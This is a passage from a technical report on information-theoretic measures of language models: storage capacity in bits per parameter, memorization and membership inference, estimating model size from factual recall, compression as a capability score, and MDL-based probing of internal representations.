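$$N\big(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}\big) + N\big(47.6 - \ell_{\text{value}}\big),$$

where N₀ is the 160 million possible names, and ℓ<sub>name</sub> and ℓ<sub>value</sub> are the average losses, in bits, on one person's name and on all of that person's attributes. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

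With a million people, a model that has learned none of the names needs 27.3 bits to encode one. A perfect model still needs 19.9 bits because the next biography could describe any of the million people, so learning the names reduces the code length by 7.3 bits per person. Counting the attributes as well, a perfect model stores 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits in all. A model that still needed 10 bits to encode each person's attributes would store 10 million fewer bits.

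Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights must have at least this many bits, apart from small terms, to reach these losses. This limit applies to an average over random datasets. No such limit exists for a single known dataset, because a designer could build the facts into the architecture.

The experiments used GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, so facts can take up a quarter of the bits in the 8-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

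Reaching 2 bits per parameter requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, though not always in the same words. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data had seven tokens of irrelevant text for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Starting each useful text with the same special token reduced the 20-fold drop to a 2-fold drop, apparently because the model learned which texts were worth storing.

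Varied wording also determines whether a model can use the facts it stores. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored nearly as many bits as models trained on many versions. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that a model trained on fixed wording could recite the facts yet answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning on similar questions. Models trained on varied wording could answer such questions after fine-tuning.

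At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Real models probably store far fewer isolated facts than this capacity would allow. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity, and that the space left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count.

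### Unintended memorization

Most training text is not a list of random facts, so a model may predict a sentence well without having seen it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can complete "2 to the power of 100 is" without having memorized the answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) separates memorization from generalization by using a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data.

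They define the unintended memorization of a text *x* as the length of its shortest description given the reference model, minus the length of its shortest description given both the reference model and the target model. These are Kolmogorov complexities, so in practice they use the models' own codelengths instead:

$$\text{mem}(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - \min\{L_{\text{target}}(x),\, L_{\text{ref}}(x)\}.$$

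If a sentence takes 90 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 with the target, the target has memorized 50 bits of it. If the target needed 100 bits, the measured memorization would be zero, because a sender with both models would use the reference.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random 64-token strings of 704 bits each. Because the strings are random, they contain no general patterns to learn, and the ideal reference is a uniform code. As the researchers added strings, the total memorized rose and then leveled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, an increase of only 9 percent from doubling the size of each weight.

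Prequential regret gave 19 bits per parameter for a billion-parameter Pythia model, roughly five times this capacity. Regret counts the bits used during learning, and the final weights do not necessarily retain all of them.

### Why the constants differ

How often a model sees each string explains some of the variation in how much it stores. About 100,000 of Morris and colleagues' strings are just enough to fill a 20-million-parameter model, which sees each one about 20,000 times in a million training steps. In one experiment with 8 million strings, the model saw each one only about 256 times and stored roughly half as much as it did with smaller datasets.

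But more exposure doesn't always raise the count to 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object". They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for the best training settings. For each dataset, they looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. On the six largest datasets, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

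Basareh and colleagues emphasize that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This can be consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the width determines only part of the model's size. The embedding table has a row of parameters for every entity, so it grows with the dataset, and in the largest experiment it contained 99 percent of the parameters. The facts in that experiment contain about 700,000 bits. The other 4,617 parameters can't have stored them all, since each would have needed to hold about 150 bits.

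Requiring perfect recall lowers the count somewhat, because a model can store more bits if it is allowed some errors. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest this effect is small, since their models were nearly perfect at 1.8 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3.

Random strings don't always give the higher number either. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of 100 binary digits and found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Some strings appeared far more often than others, as words do in ordinary text, and the rarest appeared fewer than 50 times. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a string as fully memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its digits, and as not memorized at all below that. Small transformers trained on random labels stored a similar amount, about 0.78 bits per parameter, while the adapters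 in Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

| Data to memorize | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 100 | about 1 |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Random facts, perfect recall | up to 40,000 | 2.04–2.19 |
| Random 64-token strings | 20,000 or more at capacity | 3.5–3.8 |
| Random 100-digit binary strings | fewer than 50 for the rarest | 0.5–1 |

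In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, architecture made little difference to how much well-trained models stored. Even transformers without any MLP layers stored about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Among Morris and colleagues' models, capacity at 16-bit precision ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, depending on depth and width.

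No experiment has changed the type of data while keeping everything else the same, so the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is still unexplained. In most of these studies, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters within one set-up. A developer could use this proportionality to compare two sizes of the same model, but the constant from one set-up does not reliably predict the constant in another.

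### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of web text, cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. Their reference model was the one that compressed the text best, which could be much larger than the target model. The total amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then fell, whereas with random strings it had levelled off.

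A model with enough capacity for every training sequence can lower its training loss by storing each one separately. Once the data exceed that capacity, it can lower the loss further only by using the same parameters for many sequences, which means learning patterns they share. Consistent with this, the loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent.

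Limited capacity can make networks generalize, but they can also generalize without that limit. In the grokking experiments on modular arithmetic, networks learned the rule even though they had more than enough capacity to store all the training answers.

Part of the fall in memorization also comes from the way Morris and colleagues measure it. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most sequences less well than a larger reference model does, and their formula counts memorization of those sequences as zero. Suppose the small model has memorized a phone number in a sentence, so it encodes the number in 20 fewer bits than the reference but needs 30 more bits for the other words. Its measured memorization of the sentence is zero, although someone could still extract the number.

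Tan and colleagues had a related problem with their adapters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, training with their largest dataset lowered the codelength of new random strings to about 840 bits. No training string had a codelength below the uniform code's 704 bits, so the formula counted nothing. They describe their capacities as lower bounds because the formula doesn't count strings that a model has only partly learned.

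### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Privacy researchers and copyright holders often want to know whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest test, loss-based membership inference, classifies the text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This works when memorization lowers the loss on training texts by more than loss ordinarily varies between texts.

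Morris and colleagues predicted this test's F1 score from the ratio of dataset size to capacity. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and random guessing scores 0.5 here. Their printed formula inverts the ratio, which with their fitted constants would imply that detection is easiest for an infinitely large dataset. They checked the predictions on two larger models. For the model with 1.56 billion parameters, the last column below shows total capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of training sequences.

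| Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 | Capacity per sequence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 0.95 | 0.96 | 297 |
| 77 million | 0.75 | 0.71 | 73 |
| 171 million | 0.55 | 0.55 | 33 |

The predictions were less accurate for a model with 124 million parameters, which scored 0.66 although the formula predicted 0.75. For both models, the test became nearly useless as the amount of data grew.

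Today's language models are far beyond that point. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Morris and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't work on the average training text when a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter.

That conclusion doesn't extend to every text, because models memorize some texts more than others. One of Morris and colleagues' models, trained on mostly English text well beyond its capacity, could reproduce a Japanese passage from its first token alone. Nearly all the passages it had memorized best contained rare tokens from other languages. Repetition also affects memorization, and Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which commercial language models reproduced much of the first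 Harry Potter book from the opening words of its first chapter.

Models can also become better at memorizing as they train. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on one set of random strings and then switched to a new set. The models learned the new strings with fewer exposures than the first set, and the largest one-layer model learned some after a single exposure. A model could therefore memorize more of a text that appeared only once, late in training, than the text's frequency suggests.

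Reciting a text doesn't prove that a model was trained on it either. Morris and colleagues gave models the first half of a sequence and checked whether they could complete it. Models trained on small datasets completed every training sequence. Models trained on the largest datasets completed some of theirs, but they completed unseen sequences at almost the same rate, so those successes came from general knowledge of language. An auditor would need to compare how well the model completes a suspected text with how well it completes similar texts it can't have seen.

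### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

If larger models store more facts, the number of facts a model knows might reveal its size, which many companies keep secret. Bojie Li used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026) to estimate the size of closed models through their public interfaces. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for the field and one work of a little-known computer scientist. Li chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning.

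Li's argument begins with the minimum number of parameters needed to store a set of facts. A founding year contains about 9 bits, so 1,400 such facts would fit in roughly 6,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. This minimum is far too low to be useful here, so the estimates rely on the observation that larger models tend to know rarer facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise treats recall as depending on both model size and how common the topic is.

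In the revised version of the paper, Li scored 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and the line explained 91 percent of the variance. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 percent prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate. For GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, the interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

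The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion after correcting two problems. The first was in the scoring. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper. This helped small models most, since they guess more, and flattened the fitted line of score against model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. The second problem was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, for example because several researchers shared a name.

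Sturgeon and Chan don't consider 1.5 trillion a reliable estimate, and their interval runs from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. In a reply, Li wrote that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li also listed results for different scoring rules and sets of open models, which put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers, removes 89 flawed questions and reports ranges. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, but only two of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is based on little data at that size.

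Refusals also make a model appear smaller, because the test scores them as wrong answers. Without extended reasoning, the test estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8, a later release, at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. This is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a model has lost knowledge, because training it to refuse would look like removing what it knows.

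### Counting particular knowledge

Li found that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in text. For 78 questions about entities with English Wikipedia pages, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. A company could therefore train a small model on specialized texts and give it knowledge that its size and general score would not suggest.

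Counting a model's knowledge of one subject requires a list of facts and an estimate of how well someone could guess them. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions, each with 16 equally plausible answers, and the model needs an average of 1.5 bits to encode the right one. Uniform guessing takes 4 bits per question, so the model saves 2,500 bits in total. But if knowing general chemistry narrows each question to four equally plausible answers, guessing takes only 2 bits, and the model's specific knowledge accounts for only 500 bits of savings. The evaluator would also miss any dangerous fact that wasn't on the list.

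Measuring unintended memorization requires the right reference model but no list of facts. Morris and colleagues trained their reference models on a larger collection that included the target's training data, so a reference could have memorized some of the same text. If the reference in the earlier example had memorized part of the sentence and needed 45 bits instead of 90, the target's measured memorization would fall from 50 bits to 5. An auditor verifying unlearning could avoid this problem by using the retrained reference, but for a large model that means repeating the whole training run.

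Even an accurate count of stored facts is a poor measure of skill. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable improvement in factual recall among models of the same size. The first version of this result held up in each of several tests by Sturgeon and Chan. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. Counting facts would have missed most of that improvement.

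## Text compression as a score of general capability

Counting stored facts misses skills such as reasoning. A language model uses both facts and skills to predict text, so the number of bits required to encode text outside its training data with the model might serve as a general score. Computing this score requires only the finished model's predictions, whereas regret and EDL require a record of training.

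### How a language model compresses text

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to encode a text. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text.

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 1/2, and the encoder assigns it the range from 0 to 0.5. If "cat" then has a probability of 1/8, the encoder assigns it an eighth of that range, say from 0.25 to 0.3125. Every binary fraction that begins 0.0100 lies in this range, so the digits 0100 identify both words, using one bit for "The" and three for "cat". The decoder runs the same model, divides the range in the same way and recovers the tokens one by one. The message is at most a couple of bits longer than the sum of −log₂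 *p* over the tokens.

Language models are very good compressors. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that transformer-based methods compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a particular kind. In practice, though, predictors built from compression programs are much worse than language models.

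### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Loss per token is not comparable between models that split text differently. In their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, Taylor and McCoy found that Llama 3 split the same text into 288,768 tokens and Mixtral into 328,704. Mixtral's tokens are shorter, so each is easier to predict. Correcting for this raised one Mixtral model's perplexity (2 to the power of its bits per token) by 21.6 percent.

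Dividing the total number of bits by the length of the original text removes the problem. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) gives the figures needed for a conversion. On its mixed collection of text, Llama-3.1-8B has a loss of 2.822 bits (1.956 nats) per token. The average token covers 32.84 bits, or 4.105 bytes, of uncompressed text, so the model needs 2.822 / 4.105 = 0.687 bits per byte.

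| Base model | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.822 | 4.105 | 0.687 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.868 | 4.225 | 0.679 | 0.205 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.027 | 4.353 | 0.695 | 0.229 |

Qwen3-8B looks worse than Llama-3.1-8B when compression is measured per token, but it is slightly better per byte. Some researchers use bits per character instead of bits per byte. The two are nearly equal for English, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

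The last column is Yuan and colleagues' own score, which measures efficiency:

$$\text{information capacity} = \frac{C - L + b}{\log_2 N}.$$

Here *C* is the number of bits of original text per token, *L* is the loss in bits per token, and *N* is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The offset *b*, which is −24 for this text, makes models of different sizes in the same family score about the same. It also makes the score very sensitive to the tokenizer. Llama-3.1-8B's numerator is only 6.0 bits, so a tokenizer that covers two more bits of text per token would raise the score by a third if the loss stayed the same. GLM-4-9B uses more bits and more computation per byte than Llama-3.1-8B, but its information capacity is 29 percent higher.

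Yuan and colleagues report correlations above 0.98 between information capacity and text per token. They consider this sensitivity to token length an advantage, because a model with longer tokens takes less compute to run. Bits per byte is better than information capacity for tracking capability.

### A near-linear relation in 2024

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They used 31 public base models (models without post-training) with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. To avoid text that the models had trained on, the researchers collected new material from June to October 2023: 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of code (mainly Python), and 101 million of mathematics papers.

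They compared compression of these texts with scores on 12 benchmarks: five of knowledge and common sense, three of coding and four of mathematics. The average score rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. The Pearson correlation was −0.93, and the typical error of the linear fit was 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.94 or −0.95. Models specialized in code or mathematics took only the tests in their own area, so the combined result is based on at most 19 general-purpose models.

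These codelengths leave out the weights, so they are not full description lengths. The three collections contain about 2.6 billion bits before compression, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 112 billion bits at 16-bit precision, so sending the text uncompressed would take far fewer bits than sending it compressed along with the model. Leaving out the weights is still fair when the text is newer than the model, because nobody could have designed the code around that text.

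Much of the relation between compression and benchmark scores comes from comparing small models with large ones. Six of the general-purpose models had 50 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, Llama-2-70B compressed web text best, at 0.527 bits per character, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model did worst, at 0.568, but their average scores on the knowledge benchmarks were close, at 63.1 and 62.6. Across the six models, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3 between bits per character and average score. The six scores lay within 2.2 points of each other, so noise may hide a stronger relation, but monitoring the most capable models requires comparing models that are this similar.

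The compressed text also has to match the skill being measured. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, had a correlation of −0.89 with the compressed size of web pages and −0.93 with that of textbooks. The compressed size of code was a much weaker predictor of general knowledge.

Compression helped to reveal contaminated mathematics benchmarks. Qwen-7B and Yi-6B both compressed mathematics papers to 0.483 bits per character, but Qwen-7B had an average benchmark score of 35.3 and Yi-6B had 28.0. A separate test suggested that the Qwen models' training data included problems from two of the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, which made the reported correlation stronger.

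### Newer models and newer text

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear relation between newer code models' compression and their scores on Huang and colleagues' coding tests. They then built a broader set of tests, covering more programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. After they lightly fine-tuned the models to fix answer formats, the logarithm of the combined score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character.

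In the logarithmic fit, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, which can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100 percent. Xuyang and colleagues prefer this fit because its error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. However, the first error seems to be in units of log score and the second in units of score, so comparing them doesn't show which curve fits better. The fits for single tasks were also worse than the combined fit.

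*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), the broadest recent test, measured how well 80 base models compressed 7,000 samples of newly published text from a July 2026 dataset, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, compressed the text to an average of 6.00 percent of its original size, or 0.48 bits per byte. Across all 80 models, the compressed size of technical text had a rank correlation of −0.884 with MMLU accuracy (95 percent confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783), meaning that models that compressed this text better tended to score higher on MMLU.

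Compression also followed model size closely. With *P* for the number of parameters in billions, the fitted compressed size, as a percentage of the original, is

$$3.200\,P^{-0.290} + 5.328.$$

This curve accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation between models. By this formula, increasing a model from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowers the compressed size from about 7.1 to 6.5 percent, while the fit's typical error is 0.3 points. Larger models usually do better on MMLU too, so some of the correlation with MMLU may reflect size alone.

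Some models are far from the trend. Taylor and McCoy found that Llama 4 Scout, with about 109 billion parameters, predicted Wikipedia text worse than a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On Yuan and colleagues' mixed text, the published figures imply 0.92 bits per byte for Scout and 0.82 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It is unclear whether Scout is weak for its size or only poor at predicting plain text.

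A single average also hides differences in what models are good at. Qwen models were strong on scientific papers and code, while RWKV models did better on general text. After Tan, Li and Shen removed the overall trend, a model's performance on code was unrelated to its performance on news.

The amount of context can also change the ranking. Near the start of scientific papers, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed the text slightly better than Qwen3-8B, but between 16 and 32 kilobytes in, its compressed size was 0.37 percentage points larger. RWKV models are recurrent, so they carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory.

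Testing on new text lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, because developers don't always disclose when their training data ends and a new page may copy an old one. Widely copied passages are the main concern. Even without contamination, a model with more recent training data may predict news better because it knows about recent events, not because it is more capable.

### When equal loss means equal capability

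Loss is a better guide to capability when the models share training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which models trained on the same data to equal pretraining loss had the same capabilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating bits per byte to benchmark performance. Compression is therefore more reliable for a developer comparing its own training runs than for an outsider comparing models from different companies.

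There are exceptions even then. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), an ordinary transformer had a slightly lower training loss than a new design called Keel, but Keel did better on benchmarks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best fine-tuned model.

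### Post-training, reasoning and tools

Post-training makes a model more useful as an assistant but worse at predicting ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues measured ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B before and after post-training. Its information capacity fell from 0.176 to 0.160, which implies that its loss rose from 2.6 to about 3.2 bits per token. The higher loss is equivalent to 0.78 bits per byte, worse than the 0.75 of Llama-3.2-3B, a base model less than a tenth its size. Prediction worsened most in recent models whose developers had used advanced reinforcement learning. A monitor that compared bits per byte before and after post-training would register a large loss of capability.

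Testing only base models avoids this false alarm but misses what post-training adds. In Tan, Li and Shen's tests, the base versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B compressed Python code almost equally well, to 4.82 and 4.74 percent of its original size. Yet on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the best scores reported by the models' developers were 25.7 for Gemma and 57.5 for Qwen3, according to Yuan and colleagues. Qwen3's developers used several stages of reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering, which probably explains much of the gap.

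A model's score on a task can also change while its weights stay the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with adjustable levels of reasoning effort. By the later stages of its reinforcement learning, the additional tokens at higher levels improved its results on software tasks. The model's compression of a given text is a single number, so it can't reflect this difference.

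Compression can still track capability when models use tools, if every model has the same ones. Huang and colleagues had models solve math word problems by writing programs for a computer to run. The models' scores had a linear relationship with how well they compressed a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers, and the fit was better than with either kind of text alone. Models are harder to compare this way when one has a better search engine or more time to check its work. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes measuring the whole system, by counting how many bits of hints it needs to reconstruct an acceptable result with its tools. Such a score would apply to one combination of model and tools, so an evaluator would have to repeat the measurement whenever the tools changed.

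### Skills that appear suddenly

Average loss can fall smoothly while a model's success rate on a particular task jumps. In an invented example, the model must get 20 steps right in a row to succeed. The table gives its chance of success and the number of bits needed to encode the correct solution.

| Probability of each correct step | Chance that all 20 are correct | Bits for the solution |
|---|---|---|
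| 50% | 0.0001% | 20 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.3 |

Most of the rise in success comes at the end, when few bits are left to save. If only one token in 10,000 of ordinary text depends on this skill, the improvement from 90 to 99 percent lowers the average loss by about 0.00001 bits per token, far too little to notice.

The number of bits a model needs to encode the correct solution reveals progress much earlier than accuracy does. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses this measure on mathematics, trivia and programming problems that small models almost never solve, and finds that it stays predictive even when accuracy is close to chance. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, while bits per byte and averages over several tasks are often more reliable.

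An evaluator could apply the same method to a dangerous skill, but would need correct solutions to suitable problems. A model that has the skill might also give a reference solution a low probability because it would solve the problem differently.

Even with good measurements, not every skill is predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale. Performance on the others may jump, get worse, or fall before it rises.

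### Predicting one benchmark from others

A model's scores on some benchmarks can also predict its scores on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages of those scores that best explained the differences between models. One average, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 percent.

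They then used these averages to predict performance on harder tasks:

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

Here *E<sub>m</sub>* is the error rate of model *m* on the new task, *S<sub>m</sub>* is its list of averages, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The numbers β and α come from fitting the formula to models already tested on that task. Several skills that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed this kind of smooth curve, and results from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to predict it. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

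The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, likewise merges many benchmarks into one scale. Such an index requires only a model's answers, so it can include closed models and reflect their gains from post-training and reasoning. The compression test by Tan, Li and Shen covered only base models, the largest with 36 billion parameters. Like average loss, though, an overall index could rise steadily without showing that one dangerous skill had improved much faster than the rest.

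### What compression adds, and the access it requires

Measuring compression takes much less work than running a dozen benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between compression and knowledge scores stopped improving after about 3 million characters of text. The model processes the text without generating answers, so there is nothing to grade. New text is also easier to collect than new exam questions.

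Compression can detect small differences between models. When Huang and colleagues drew three different samples of web text, a model's result typically varied by only 0.002 bits per character, while the best and worst general-purpose models differed by 0.122. Compression also has no fixed maximum score, unlike HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the models already averaged above 80 percent, which made them hard to tell apart. Improvement in compression is still limited, because some of any text is unpredictable. Tan, Li and Shen's curve flattens toward 5.3 percent of the original size, although better training methods could lower that limit.

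To calculate the score, an evaluator needs the probability that the model assigns to every token of a chosen text. Many companies withhold these probabilities for their closed models. Probabilities for a few likely words in the model's own answers would not be enough. The probabilities must also exclude the adjustments that companies often make when generating text. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7, a common adjustment, raised Qwen3-8B's measured loss by 10 percent in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

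Developers have all of this for their own models and can measure every checkpoint during pretraining. Outside evaluators may lack what they need even when a company publishes a model's weights. Yuan and colleagues could not accurately assess OpenAI's gpt-oss or Microsoft's Phi-4, because the companies had released only the post-trained versions.

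## Probing what a model's internal representations encode

A compression score depends only on a model's output probabilities. A model may hold information that those probabilities don't reflect, for example after a developer has trained it not to answer certain questions. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations while the model stays fixed.

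A probe may be accurate on new examples because the activations encode the property, or because the probe learned the property from its training labels and used the activations only to tell inputs apart. A large enough probe can do the latter with almost any activations.

### Charging for the probe's effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed evaluating probes by the codelength of the labels given the activations instead of by accuracy. With both the prequential and the variational code, the codelength depends on how much the probe has to learn as well as on its final errors. If the activations represent the property clearly, a small probe can learn it from few examples, and the codelength is short.

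Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 represents each word in isolation, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The probe had to label 950,028 words with their parts of speech. For comparison, they also used a control task invented by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorize them.

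| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Prequential codelength, real tags | Prequential codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word alone determines its random tag, while the real part of speech of a word like "run" also depends on the sentence. But the random tags took 75 percent more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code gave a similar result, and its training method removed unneeded units from the probe. Of the 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, 33 and 49 remained for the real tags, while 214 and 137 remained for the random ones.

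The variational codes were 6 to 15 percent shorter than the prequential ones, whereas Blier and Ollivier's variational codes for image labels were two to six times as long as their prequential codes. Voita and Titov suspect that a weakness in the earlier variational method caused the difference. Codelength was more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their codelengths stayed well apart.

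Another test compared trained ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were replaced with random matrices. A probe on layer 1 identified parts of speech with 97.8 percent accuracy for the trained model and 95.7 percent for the random one. The prequential codelengths differed much more, at 192 kbits for the trained model and 294 for the random one. Codes were shorter with the trained model across the seven tasks tested, with one exception. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer with the trained model.

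### Rankings that change with the amount of data

A codelength covers a particular number of labels, and changing that number can reverse a comparison between two representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with the following problem, to which this report adds the numbers. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label indicates whether a fixed, hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation of the input is a single bit that matches the label 90 percent of the time, and the other is the raw string.

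A probe that copies the single bit needs 0.47 bits for every label, plus a few bits to learn how reliable that bit is. With the raw string, each labeled example gives an ideal probe an equation about the hidden subset. Each equation that doesn't follow from earlier ones takes one bit, so the probe needs 100 bits to identify the subset and none after that.

| Labels | Single bit: codelength | Single bit: accuracy | Raw string: codelength | Raw string: accuracy |
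|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 bits | 90% | 50 bits | 50% |
| 150 | 70 bits | 90% | 100 bits | 100% |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 90% | 100 bits | 100% |

The raw string overtakes the single bit in accuracy soon after 100 labels, but its codelength becomes shorter only after about 213 labels. Between those points, accuracy and codelength rank the two representations differently.

Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed surplus description length (SDL), in a more general form than the one that subtracts the best attainable loss. The evaluator chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and adds up only the loss above it:

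$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big),$$

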